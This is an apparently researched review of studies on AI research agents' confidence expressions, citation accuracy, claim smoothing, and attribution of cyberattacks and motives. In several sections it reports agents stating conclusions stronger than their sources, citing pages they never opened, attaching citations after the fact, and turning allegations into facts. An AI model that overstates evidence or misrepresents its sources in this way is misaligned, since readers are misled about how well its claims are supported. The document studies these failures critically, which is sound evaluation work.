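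The other 12 claims had too little evidence for a verdict, so the calculation left them out. This may matter little for biographies, but in a report about a cyberattack the claims that nobody can settle are likely to be about motives and effects, so a calibration score would cover mostly the easy claims. Wrong labels also distort calibration scores. In the same paper's question-answering tests, some answers counted as wrong only because the reference answer had a different form, such as "James Hazell" for "Hazell". Correcting the labels raised measured accuracy by three to four points and made the models look better calibrated. Labels for intent claims would probably contain more errors, because people disagree about motives much more than about names.

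### Do the words match the model's internal confidence?

A model might have a reasonable internal estimate of its confidence but report it badly. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested this with 30 open models and ten tasks. They asked each model to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 10. They compared this rating with the token probability of the chosen answer for the eight tasks with a fixed set of answers, and with semantic entropy for the other two.

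They looked at association (whether the rating and the token probability rise and fall together), magnitude agreement (whether the two are close) and calibration (whether the rating matches accuracy). A rating can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a rating that was always 20 points above the token probability would have perfect association but poor agreement, and neither association nor agreement would make it calibrated.

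On individual questions, the average correlation between rating and token probability was only 0.135, so one accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other. The correlation was 0.48 when Zhang and colleagues first averaged the ratings and probabilities for each combination of task, model and prompt. The lower figure is the relevant one for a reader deciding whether to believe a particular claim.

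Instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests, had an average ECE of 0.287, compared with 0.191 for models without this tuning. Their ratings and token probabilities both tended to cluster near the top of the scale, which made it hard to distinguish one answer from another. Adding criticism, praise or irrelevant text to the prompt raised the ratings but weakened their link to the token probabilities. Telling models to reflect their internal probabilities did not significantly help.

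The ratings were still useful for ranking answers. In a small test with GPT-4.1 nano, Zhang and colleagues took 16 answers to each question and chose the final answer by vote. Accuracy was 73.1% with equal votes and 78.3% with votes weighted by the model's ratings. The low correlation also doesn't show whether the ratings or the token probabilities were wrong, since token probabilities can be miscalibrated too.

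Reports usually contain words, not ratings. A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but still use it consistently, in which case a developer could translate it. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for such consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They measured a model's internal confidence in a sentence s by sampling more answers to the same question:

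confidence(s) = 1 − (answers that contradict s / all sampled answers)

The internal confidence of a hedge is the average internal confidence of all sentences that contain it. If a model writes "I think" in three sentences with internal confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the internal confidence of "I think" is 0.7.

When Liu and Cohan used these values to predict a model's confidence in new sentences from the same dataset, the average error was between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the model. On other datasets, it was between 0.12 and 0.29. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. Different hedges tended to have similar values within a dataset, so a change from "possibly" to "probably" may be weak evidence that the model's confidence has changed.

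Most models kept their hedges in a fairly stable order from one dataset to another, but much of that stability came from sentences with no hedge. For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation between datasets was 0.88 with those sentences and 0.27 without them. Leaving them out lowered it from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash but didn't lower it for one small model. Whether a sentence has a hedge is therefore more informative than which hedge it has. Liu and Cohan compared datasets, not claim types, but their results are a reason to doubt that "probably" means the same thing before an occurrence claim as before an intent claim.

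### Saying less instead of hedging

A writer who isn't sure of a precise claim can also make a vaguer one. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, automated this for factual questions:

1. A model, Llama 3 8B, answers the same question 100 times.
2. GPT-4o groups answers with the same meaning. The most common answer forms the first set.
3. GPT-4o adds the most similar answers, then less similar ones, which produces a series of larger and larger sets.
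4. For each set, GPT-4o writes a claim that covers the answers inside it and excludes the others.
5. The researchers use half of the questions to find how large a set must be for the claims to reach a target accuracy. They test the result on the other half.

When asked where the singer Pepi Litman was born, the model most often gave the wrong answer "Kyiv". The method broadened this to a major cultural and historical center "in central or eastern Ukraine", and then to one anywhere in Ukraine. On both question sets that Jiang and colleagues tried, accuracy rose as the claims became vaguer and stayed within the range the method guaranteed.

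A report could do the same with attribution. "Group X attacked the plant" might become "a criminal group attacked the plant" or just "someone attacked the plant". A vaguer claim needs no hedge that a later step could drop, and a checker can verify it in the usual way. But a claim can become too vague to be useful. A model that Jiang and colleagues trained on their examples changed "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" first to "in the year 1994" and then, for higher confidence, to a day that is "not a typical or common birthdate".

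Like a pooled score, the guarantee covers only average accuracy over all questions. Jiang and colleagues gave both halves of one dataset the same mix of answer types, such as people, dates and numbers, but didn't guarantee accuracy for each type. A report could meet a 90% target even if far fewer than 90% of its claims about motives were correct.

### Commitment, evidence and truth

Hedging words can convey the type of evidence for a claim as well as its probability. *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models* (Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen, 2025) uses a linguistic scheme that separates the type of evidence from the degree of commitment. Evidence is direct if the speaker saw the event, and indirect if the speaker inferred it or heard about it from someone else. Commitment can be full, partial or neutral. In the newspaper's sentence about the outage, "officials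 said" gives the type of evidence and "probably" gives the degree of commitment. "The outage must have been deliberate" expresses strong commitment to something the speaker only inferred.

Li and colleagues tested whether eight open models choose the right words in very simple stories. In one story, a toy is in one of three boxes. If the story rules out two boxes, the toy "has to" be in the third. If it rules out only one, the toy "may" be in either of the others. The four larger models, with 70 to 72 billion parameters, chose correctly 80% to 95% of the time, and the four smaller ones 51% to 72%. All eight did better when the right answer was "has to".

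Qwen2-7B got 51.2% of single questions right but only 2.4% of pairs, in which the same story appears once with each ending. It must have given the same answer to both versions almost every time. The models also had trouble choosing between "know", "believe" and "doubt", and the best scored 72.8%. These models are now old, and newer ones probably do better. But the test shows a source of overstatement that no calibration score would identify, because a model can understand the evidence and still write "must" where only "may" is justified.

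Evidence of the same type can vary in strength, since two inferences can rest on very different amounts of data. Medical organizations grade the strength of evidence separately from its type, much as intelligence analysts grade analytic confidence separately from likelihood. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) sorted about 20,600 medical claims into high, moderate, low and very low grades and tested whether 22 open models represent these grades.

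Strength of evidence is different from truth. The claims include some about 395 medical practices that were standard until randomized trials overturned them. Most of these practices had seemed well supported, but the claims that they worked were false. Weak evidence can also point to a true conclusion. A model that only estimated whether claims were true would miss this difference, and so would a benchmark that only scored truth.

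Tayebi Arasteh trained a simple classifier to predict each claim's grade from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading the claim. He also asked the model to state the grade. The last row of this table follows from his test set, in which 1,501 of 3,093 claims had the grade "low":

| Method | Claims graded correctly |
|---|---|
| Classifier reading the activations (median) | 47.1% |
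| Model's stated grade, without examples (median) | 22.2% |
| Model's stated grade, with eight examples (median) | 21.8% |
| Always answering "low" | 48.5% |

The stated grades were no better than picking one of the four at random and had almost no correlation with the true grades. The classifier scored 47.1%, much higher than the stated grades but slightly lower than always answering "low" would have. Its median AUROC of about 0.72 is stronger evidence for a signal in the activations, because a constant answer would score only 0.5.

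A classifier that only counted words and word fragments in the claims reached an AUROC of 0.79, higher than the classifier that used the models' activations. When Tayebi Arasteh trained the activation classifier on two grading systems and tested it on a third, it did little better than chance. It seems to have learned the vocabulary of particular sources and topics, so it would be too generous to conclude that the models understood the evidence but failed to say so. He also found that the internal signal for grade did not predict truth, but few of the claims he tested allowed a clean comparison of the two.

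These models' stated evidence grades were useless to a developer, but an inexpensive external check could flag some weakly supported claims. Tayebi Arasteh adds that better prompts or a little training might close part of the gap. He did not test closed models.

### An agent that puts confidence on its claims

*Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (Yuan, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a deep research agent that prints confidence levels in its reports. The agent has a planner that divides a topic into sections, a researcher that searches and reads, and a writer. After each step, the researcher gives its current conclusion a confidence score, which can fall if the new material is thin or contradictory. In the finished report, many sentences are followed by a confidence tag from 0 to 10.

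Yuan and colleagues ran three tests:

| Test | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Accuracy on hard multiple-choice questions | 61.6%, the best of eight models |
| xBench-DeepSearch | Normalized ECE on search questions | 0.34, the best of seven; Claude Sonnet 4 was next at 0.36 |
| DeepResearch Bench | Overall quality of reports | 34.1, twelfth of 20 systems; the best scored 48.9 |

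None of these tests checked whether the tags in the reports were right. The calibration test used separate questions with known answers, and even there the error was large, at 0.34. The report test scored qualities such as depth and readability. According to the abstract, the method "significantly increases user trust", but the paper describes no experiment with users, and higher trust would be good only if the tags were accurate.

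The meaning of the tags is also unclear. Yuan and colleagues describe the score as an assessment of how well the evidence supports a conclusion, not a direct estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. That is closer to analytic confidence than to likelihood. But expected calibration error (ECE) treats the score as a likelihood by comparing it with how often answers are correct.

Yuan and colleagues count scores above 6 as high confidence and scores below 4 as low. They describe Warren Buffett's preference for companies with lasting competitive advantages, and his investment in Coca-Cola, as an example of a high-confidence claim. But in their example report, about the investors Buffett, Duan Yongping and Charlie Munger, the preference has a score of 5, and the sentence giving Coca-Cola's share of his company's portfolio, a figure anyone can look up, has a 3.

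They also list Buffett's motives for buying technology stocks among the low-confidence claims, which is sensible for claims about intent. But the tags don't consistently separate motives from events. In one passage, the agent writes that Buffett bought 265 million shares of Occidental Petroleum, that his stake reached 27.8%, and that he bought because he believed the company was undervalued. A single tag, 5, follows all three claims, so a reader can't tell which it describes.

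## What do citation benchmarks check, and what do they miss?

A link at the end of a sentence, like a confidence tag, may cover only some of the sentence's claims. Even a link for a single claim can go wrong in several ways, and each needs its own test:

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Does the cited page exist? | Request the address and see what comes back. |
| Does it back the claim? | Compare the claim with the page. |
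| Does it back the claim at the stated strength? | Look for limits and contrary findings that the claim leaves out. |
| Did the model rely on the page? | Change the pages and see whether the answer or the citation changes. |

Most benchmarks test only whether the page backs the claim.

### Precision and recall

Suppose a report on the mayor's emails has three sentences:

| Sentence | Cited pages | Do they back it? |
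|---|---|---|
| The emails appeared online a month before the election. | A and B | Yes, both |
| A foreign intelligence service leaked them. | C | No, C says only that officials suspect the service |
| The mayor lost by 400 votes. | None | – |

Citation precision is the share of citations that back their sentence, here 2 of 3. Citation recall is the share of sentences backed by their citations, here 1 of 3. A model could reach 100% precision by deleting the link to C, but the report would still contain the claim about the foreign service, now without a source.

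The idea behind citation benchmarks goes back to a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources, which Hannah Rashkin and colleagues proposed for text written by language models. A statement meets the standard if a reader could fairly put "according to this source" in front of it. In 2023, Tianyu Gao and colleagues released ALCE, a benchmark that automates such checks by using a second model to test whether the cited passages imply each sentence.

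Later benchmarks for deep research agents use related measures under different names. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) split a report into small claims and count the ones that their cited pages support. They report this count as a share of the claims with a citation, and separately as a share of all claims. They call the first share "citation faithfulness", but it measures citation support. On one set of questions, OpenAI's agent scored 63.6% on the first measure and 28.8% on the second, which suggests that fewer than half of its claims had a citation.

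*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares two grids that match an answer's statements with sources. One records which sources each statement cites, and the other records which sources support it. In the paper's example, an answer has 7 citations, 4 of them correct, and the second grid contains 10 pairs in which a source supports a statement. Citation accuracy is therefore 4/7, or 57%, and "citation thoroughness" is 4/10, or 40%. Thoroughness falls when a statement cites one supporting source but omits others, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that readers lack evidence.

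In an August 2025 test, nine public systems answered 303 questions. Among the deep research agents, GPT-5's had the highest citation accuracy, at 79.1%, and Perplexity's had 58.0%. Of the relevant statements from GPT-5's agent, 12.5% had no support in any listed source, compared with 97.5% for Perplexity's. Perplexity's two figures are hard to reconcile, because a statement with an accurate citation is supported. Most of its accurate citations may have been on statements that the judge labeled irrelevant to the question, which the 97.5% figure leaves out.

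### Links that don't open

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks for research agents don't check whether cited addresses exist. That can distort the other scores. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues could not read about 15% of the pages, which were paywalled or missing, and excluded them from the calculations that needed the text. If the model had made up the address of page C in the example, excluding that page would raise precision from 2/3 to 2/2.

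Counting every unreadable page as a failure would also be unfair. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, examined 19,574 steps that a search agent took on four benchmarks. The agent ran into a website's defenses against automated visitors in 1,127 steps and tried to open a page that didn't exist in only 42. It was trying to read these pages while searching, not citing them, but the counts suggest that a failed download is weak evidence of an invented source. Benchmarks should therefore report missing pages and blocked pages separately.

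### An accusation cited for the deed

Suppose a newspaper writes, "After Sunday's attack on the plant, police accused group X, which denies involvement." A research assistant writes, "Group X attacked the plant," and links to the article.

A judge using the citation-precision prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) would accept this citation, because the article mentions the plant, the attack and group X. The prompt tests little more than whether a source is on topic. It has only two grades, and a source is relevant if it backs "some key points" of the statement and irrelevant if the two are "almost unrelated".

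The prompt in *Dr.Credit* (2026) is stricter. The judge splits the claim into its important parts and gives 2 points only if the source directly supports all of them, "including every important qualifier". It gives 1 point if the source supports at least one part and 0 if the source supports none. When in doubt, the judge must choose the lower score. The article supports the claim that somebody attacked the plant but not that group X did it, so the citation should get 1 point.

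Even this prompt has a gap. Its rule about qualifiers covers those in the claim, but here the qualifier is in the article and the assistant has dropped it. A judge that takes the police at their word could still give 2 points. An additional instruction would address the problem directly:

> If a source reports that somebody alleges, suspects or believes something, it supports the claim that they said so but does not fully support what they said.

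"Police have accused group X of attacking the plant" would then get full marks, but "Group X attacked the plant" would not. Scoring the second sentence's two claims separately would be better still, with 2 points for the claim that the attack happened and 0 for the claim that group X did it. None of the benchmarks described here reports citation support by claim type.

Sometimes the evidence exists, but the answer doesn't cite it for that claim. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a substantial share of claims were supported by a page the answer cited for something else, and that others were supported only by search results it never cited. Hirsch and colleagues traced such mistakes to individual agents and found a sentence about central banks' reserves whose World Bank source had been replaced with a link to a different survey.

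### Support and truth as separate verdicts

*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that gives two verdicts on a claim. For the citation verdict, the judge decides whether the cited pages back the claim, using only those pages. For the fact verdict, it decides whether the claim is true, and may also use what it finds in a further search. Either verdict can be "supported", "partial", "contradicted" or "insufficient material", and the citation verdict can also be "not cited". If a source backs only one component of a claim, the verdict must be "partial".

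Here is how the labels would apply to "Group X attacked the plant":

| Situation | Citation | Fact |
|---|---|---|
| The article reports an accusation, and a search finds nothing more. | Partial | Partial |
| The article reports an accusation, and a court later convicts the group. | Partial | Supported |
| The article says that the group did it, but later evidence clears the group. | Supported | Contradicted |
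| The article won't open, but the court's judgment confirms the claim. | Insufficient material | Supported |

The judge can't revise the citation verdict after the further search. Otherwise, a model that correctly guessed the culprit would get credit for citing a source that never named one.

Wu and colleagues compared reports by nine systems on 40 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, using 1,099 human-reviewed criteria, 144 of which were about evidence. The judge triggers a check only when the result could change a score. One check found that Gemini had described the operating temperatures of a machine for removing alcohol from wine but cited a study of a different machine. This lowered the report's score on one evidence criterion from 4 to 3 out of 5. A lenient judge would probably have accepted the source because it was on the right topic.

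ChatGPT Deep Research, running on GPT-6, had the highest evidence score, at 86.1 out of 100. Gemini's agent scored 46.1 and Qwen's 39.6. The criteria cover source quality as well as citation support, and the judge checks only some claims, so these scores aren't percentages of supported citations.

### Uncited claims and revised reports

A citation score provides little information about uncited claims. Yu and colleagues ran two agents on 100 report-writing tasks and had GPT-5 check for several kinds of error. Open Deep Research, running on GPT-5, made claims unsupported by anything it had retrieved in 25 of its reports. Step Deep Research, running on Step-3.5-Flash, did so in 80. Yet their scores on FACT, a widely used citation test, were close, at 0.47 and 0.41. A developer who looked only at FACT would have missed most of the difference between the agents. The agents differed in both design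 and underlying model, so the experiment can't show which caused the difference in their results.

The judge also flagged 10 reports from Open Deep Research and 23 from Step Deep Research for ignoring contradictions between sources or relying too heavily on one source. A conclusion in such a report can still have an accurate citation, because the page that contradicts it is not the one cited.

Citations can also get worse when a user asks for changes. Chen and colleagues gave five agents simulated feedback on their reports. The agents usually made more than 90% of the requested changes, but they damaged 16% to 28% of the content that had been satisfactory. Even when the feedback concerned only formatting, such as adding bullet points, citation support in the reports of OpenAI's agent fell by 9 to 20 percentage points, depending on the question set. Citation support in the reports of DR Tulu,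 an open agent, changed much less, ranging from a fall of 6 points to a gain of 1 across all types of feedback.

Citation support fell most, by 56 to 67 points, when Perplexity's agent was told simply to reflect on its report and revise it, mainly because 68% of the revised reports had no citations. Chen and colleagues also tried giving agents a detailed editing plan, or handing the revision to a separate model. Both reduced the damage to content, but after requests for new content, the citation support of OpenAI's agent fell further with these remedies than without them. The study used a small OpenAI model, o4-mini, so newer agents may revise more carefully, but a benchmark that scores only first drafts wouldn't show whether they do.

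### Claims stronger than their sources

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, test strength directly. They use "smoothing" for a conclusion that has some support but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole allows. Their method, SmoothScore, works like this:

1. A model extracts the report's main conclusions, with any hedges and limits.
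2. One agent searches the full text of all the cited documents for evidence in favor of each conclusion. Another searches the same documents for evidence that limits or contradicts it.
3. A model groups the evidence by topic, so that findings on the same point are side by side.
4. A judge scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. A score of 3 means that the conclusion is materially too strong, and 4 or more means severely so.

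In one report, an agent concluded that generating images from tokens looked more promising than an approach based on Stable Diffusion. A paper it cited reported that people preferred the token-based model's images, but a table in the same paper showed that the model scored lower than a competing model on an automatic test. A judge checking only whether the paper contained support for the conclusion could accept the citation despite that result.

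On ResearcherBench, one of four sets of questions, the results were:

| System | Materially or severely too strong | Severely too strong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

One likely cause is that agents often cite pages they haven't opened. Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited and Sonnet 5 only 2%. Luna worked mostly from search extracts (median length 585 characters), which may leave out limits stated further down the page.

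Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full documents, instructions to match their claims to the evidence, or both. Luna's share of overly strong conclusions fell from 29% to 26% with instructions alone, 23% with documents alone and 12% with both. Sonnet 5's fell from 61% to 44% with instructions alone, 51% with documents alone and 25% with both. Models need to see the limits on a finding to report them, but may still leave them out.

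### Whether the model used the source

A model may write from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and then find a page to cite. The citation is correct, but the answer didn't come from the page. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the page supports the statement and helped to cause it. They call finding a source afterwards "post-rationalization".

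Researchers tested whether the model Command R+ chooses citations by matching words. They had it answer questions from five retrieved passages, copied a few words from its answer into a passage it hadn't cited for that statement, and asked again. If the citation moved to the altered passage, they took this as a sign of word matching. The model cited the altered passage 57% of the time when the passage had seemed relevant but had gone uncited, and 12% when it came from a random document.

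In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of an unrelated Batman episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode, although the article about Ledger was still available.

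They also added a control, in which they asked again without the planted words. When the altered passage was one that the answer already cited for another sentence, the model cited it somewhere in 79% to 90% of the new answers. It cited the same passage in 100% of the answers without the planted words, so a raw count can be misleading. When the answer hadn't already cited the passage, the control rate was essentially zero, and planting the words moved 9% to 15% of citations on three sets of Wikipedia questions and 3% on a set of web pages. The fall from 57% doesn't show that models have improved, because the two experiments used different models and counted differently.

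Three search agents trained from the same Qwen model with rewards for correct answers were no more faithful. The experiment would probably have detected an improvement of 7 points or more but could have missed a smaller one.

Khan and Bhuyan point out that once the words are in the passage, a model may cite it simply because it was told to answer from the passages. They didn't check by hand how often this was the better explanation. The test shows that a few matching words can attract a citation, but it can't prove that the original citation was unfaithful.

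For a reader who only wants to check a claim, whether the cited source supports the claim matters more than whether the model relied on that source (faithfulness). Faithfulness matters when a source changes. If a newspaper retracts its article about group X, an assistant that relied on the article should reconsider the claim. But if the claim came from the model's training data, removing the citation won't remove the reason the model made it.

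### Judges and the pages they read

Almost all these figures depend on models acting as judges. Researchers have compared some of them with people:

| Study | What the judge decides | Match with people |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Whether a page backs a statement | Correlation of 0.62 over 100 checks |
| Singha Roy and colleagues | How far a conclusion exceeds its evidence, from 1 to 5 | Same score for 56% of 73 claims, within one point for 93% |
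| Wu and colleagues | Which of two reports has better evidence | 58.75% of 80 pairs |

Singha Roy and colleagues' two annotators gave the same score to 58% of claims, and the judge matched one of them about as often. But when the judge rated a conclusion materially too strong, that annotator agreed only 62% of the time. The percentages for each system may therefore be quite inaccurate, although judging errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 27% and 93%.

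In Wu and colleagues' comparison, the judge and the human reviewer agreed least on evidence. The reviewer received the two reports but not the judge's findings, so some disagreements may have arisen because only the judge had checked the sources. On overall quality, the judge matched the reviewer on 69 of 80 pairs, with or without the results of those checks. A developer who tuned a judge only to match readers' overall preferences could therefore remove the citation checks and see no drop in agreement.

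A judge can also report the right average while missing the errors that matter. Suppose 90 of 100 citations are good. If the judge wrongly rejects 4 good ones and wrongly accepts 4 bad ones, it will report 90% support and match human ratings on 92 citations, but miss 4 of the 10 bad ones. Researchers should therefore report how many unsupported claims a judge catches, and test it on cases such as accusations presented as facts.

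Pages that the judge can't read cause further errors. Wu and colleagues told the judge in their prompts that failing to obtain a source doesn't contradict the claim, but in their audit they found that it had sometimes lowered scores for inaccessible sources anyway. A program could avoid this by labeling such citations "insufficient material" before the judge sees them.

Shortened pages are harder to notice because the judge still has something to read. *DEEPRUBRIC*'s prompt gives the judge only the cited extracts. If an extract says that group X attacked the plant, and the article's next paragraph explains that this is a police allegation, an agent and a judge that read only the extract will both mistake the allegation for fact. Singha Roy and colleagues avoid this by searching the full text, which uses more resources but gives the judge a chance to find what the agent never read.

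## How well do models judge who did something and why?

When a newspaper reports that police have accused group X of a crime, a research assistant can report the accusation accurately whether or not it is true. To say how likely it is that group X did it, the assistant has to weigh the evidence. Motive is usually even harder to judge, because several motives can lead to the same act.

### What ties an attack to a group

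Investigators of a cyberattack compare its traces with records of earlier attacks. *AURA* (Rani and Shukla, 2025) lists the main kinds of evidence: malicious software and other tools, internet addresses and domain names, the attackers' habitual techniques, and timing. In one 2025 campaign, the attackers used a spying program called Crimson RAT, sent deceptive emails, and set up domain names that imitated Indian government sites. This evidence fits APT36, a group linked to Pakistan that has often attacked Indian government and military organizations.

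The strength of a trace as evidence against one group depends on how likely other groups are to leave it. Suppose group X uses a certain tool in 60% of its attacks, and other groups use it in 2% of theirs. Finding the tool multiplies the odds that group X was responsible by 30, which raises a 10% probability to about 77%. But if somebody posts the tool online and other groups start using it in 30% of their attacks, finding it only doubles the odds, which raises the same 10% to about 18%.

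In a false-flag attack, the attackers plant traces that point to somebody else. Anyone can copy a tool or register a misleading domain name, so these clues deserve less weight when an attacker has a reason to deceive. Rani and Shukla report that researchers have turned to attackers' habitual techniques because these tend to last longer. However, groups working for the same country may share techniques as well as tools.

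### Finding the culprit in a report

A research assistant often gets this evidence second-hand, from security firms' reports. In *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025) asked three models to extract the main facts from 350 reports. The reports averaged 3,009 words and covered 86 groups. Such reports often mention other groups that used the same methods, so a model can easily pick the wrong name.

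| Model | Correct group | Correct group and start date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 72% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89% | 77% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 89% | 74% |

The models only had to repeat a conclusion that human investigators had already reached, but they named the wrong group in more than 10% of reports. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered their scores for naming the group to 82–84%, and further training on similar reports lowered them to 68–80%.

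Mezzi and colleagues also repeated each request ten times, with settings that minimize randomness. The intervals for the average scores were at most 3 percentage points wide, which is a small spread for models they call inconsistent, although individual answers can change without much effect on the average.

Mezzi and colleagues tested calibration only for GPT-4o, using token probabilities. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.16 for the group and 0.25 for the group and start date together. After further training, these errors rose to 0.25 and 0.48. Mezzi and colleagues describe the models as overconfident, but before the further training GPT-4o must have been underconfident in some of its answers about the group. It was right about the group 87% of the time, so complete confidence in every answer would have produced an error of only 0.13, less than the measured 0.16.

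### Naming a group or only a country

AURA, the system that Rani and Shukla built, has a task closer to an investigator's. GPT-4o first reduces a report to a list of technical evidence. AURA then searches 2,199 older reports for similar attacks, and a model names the likeliest group, a second candidate and the countries they may be linked to, with a written justification. Rani and Shukla tested it on 30 reports published after the models' training data ended, with web search turned off. The two best models got these results:

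| Final model | Group: first choice | Group: either choice | Country: first choice | Country: either choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19 of 30 | 22 of 30 | 26 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

The scoring was generous because each model had three attempts at every report and needed only one to be correct. Each attempt allowed two candidates, so a model could name up to six groups per report. The test was also small. GPT-4o got 19 groups right, and the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from roughly 46% to 78%.

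AURA can name the wrong group but the right country. In one case, it chose APT29 when the right answer was APT28, and both are Russian. In another, it chose Kimsuky instead of the Lazarus Group, and both are North Korean. The right group was its second candidate both times. A report on the first attack should therefore express more confidence that a Russian group was responsible than that APT29 was. Listing two ranked candidates helps with this, but it doesn't show how much more likely the first is than the second.

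AURA's written justifications could mislead a reader about how well the evidence supports its choice of group. For APT29, the system cited government and military targets and deceptive emails, which fit many groups. GPT-4o graded the justifications for fluency, clarity, coherence and informativeness, and gave them an average of 8.87 out of 10 for fluency. None of these grades measures whether the evidence favored the chosen group over other groups.

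All the models in these two studies date from 2024. Their scores show which parts of the task are difficult but are a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026.

### One action, several motives

If a foreign service leaked the mayor's emails, it may have wanted to unseat the mayor, embarrass the national government, or show other politicians what it could do. The leak alone fits all three. An intercepted order that mentions the election would point to the first motive, because the service would be much less likely to write such an order if it had either of the others.

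Models can also read opposite motives into the same events. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) gave five models news published before each of 11 moments in the Middle East conflict that broke out in February 2026. At the first moment, on 27 February, the United States had massed forces near Iran while talks continued in Geneva. GPT-5.4 interpreted the buildup as a way to gain leverage in the talks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged that the buildup had gone too far for the United States to keep relying on diplomacy. Gemini 3.1 Flash leaned towards war when asked about military strikes and towards a deal when asked about diplomacy.

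The United States and Israel attacked the next day. This made Claude's forecast look better, but it doesn't show what the American government intended on 27 February. The government may have already decided on war, or it may have wanted a deal and given up on it overnight.

### Proposing a motive and then testing it

Quan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Latent Intentions*, propose a method called Attributional Natural Language Inference. Despite its name, it mainly concerns intent claims. Ordinary natural language inference asks whether one text follows from another. The new method has two stages:

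1. **Propose.** The model lists possible intentions and chooses the one that best explains what the actors said and did. Philosophers call this abduction.
2. **Deduce.** The model combines the observations P with the chosen intention h and looks for a conclusion C that must be true if both are true: P ∪ {h} ⊨ C.

In one example, a company is about to be sold when its chief executive cancels the final meeting and says the company is considering other options. The press reports that the company's board has talked to a second bidder. The model compares two explanations, that the company wants a bidding war and that it needs more time for checks. It chooses the first and concludes that the buyer should make a slightly better offer with a deadline.

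This method is more orderly than jumping straight to a motive, but the second stage can present a guess as a fact. If the bidding-war explanation has a probability of 55%, the advice depends on something that is 45% likely to be false. A research assistant that used the method would need to carry the 55% through to its conclusion.

Quan and colleagues tested the method with a six-player word game. Five players receive the same word, such as "banana", and the sixth, the spy, receives a different one, such as "apple". At first nobody, including the spy, knows who the spy is. Each player describes their word in one sentence without lying, and then everyone votes to eliminate a suspect. The spy wins by surviving until only two players are left.

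They compared three kinds of player. The simplest used deduction alone. The second first guessed who held which role. The third also guessed the other side's word and used a theorem prover, a program that checks logical steps, to test its guesses against the descriptions. The average win rates as spy were:

| Player | Win rate | Wins implied, out of 240 games |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction only | 9.58% | 23 |
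| Propose, then deduce | 13.75% | 33 |
| Propose, then deduce, with a theorem prover | 17.08% | 41 |

The difference between the first and last rows is probably real, but there were too few games to clearly separate the middle row from either. Each kind of spy also faced different opponents, teams made up of the other two kinds, so the strongest spies never faced the strongest teams. In a separate contest where every spy faced the same opponents, the players with a theorem prover again won most often.

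Spies would win a third of games if everyone voted at random, but even the best spies won less often than that. Win rates therefore depend heavily on how well the other players detect the spy. They also partly measure how well the spy blends in, which is a different skill from inferring what others want.

Quan and colleagues acknowledge that "intention" in this game means little more than a hidden role with two possible values. Real motives aren't limited to a short list, and real actors lie. The study also used four old models, including GPT-4o. The results support having a model consider other players' roles before it acts, but they don't show that it can identify a government's or a criminal's motives.

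### Forecasts in a war

The study of the Middle East conflict used newer models and real events. Li and colleagues asked 42 questions with answers they could check later, such as whether Iran would try to disrupt shipping. Each model gave a probability p, and the outcome y was 1 if the event had happened by the cutoff date and 0 if it hadn't. The score was

score = 1 − average of |p − y|

A perfect forecaster would score 1, and one that always answered 50% would score 0.5. Averaged over the five models, the results were:

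| Theme | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Economic shocks | 9 | 0.79 |
| Outbreak of the war | 13 | 0.74 |
| Spread to other countries | 13 | 0.67 |
| Political signals and leadership | 7 | 0.67 |

All five models scored higher on economic shocks than on political signals. Li and colleagues conclude that models trace the downstream effects of events more reliably than they interpret "ambiguous strategic intent".

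That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is weak. None of the 42 questions was directly about a motive, and some of the economic ones look easy, such as whether gas prices would rise after Qatar halted production. The gap also depends on a few moments. The score was 0.76 for questions about Iran's new leader, slightly higher than the 0.73 for questions about attacks on oil tankers. It was 0.85 for questions about Qatar's production halt and 0.61 for those about an Iranian apology to its neighbors.

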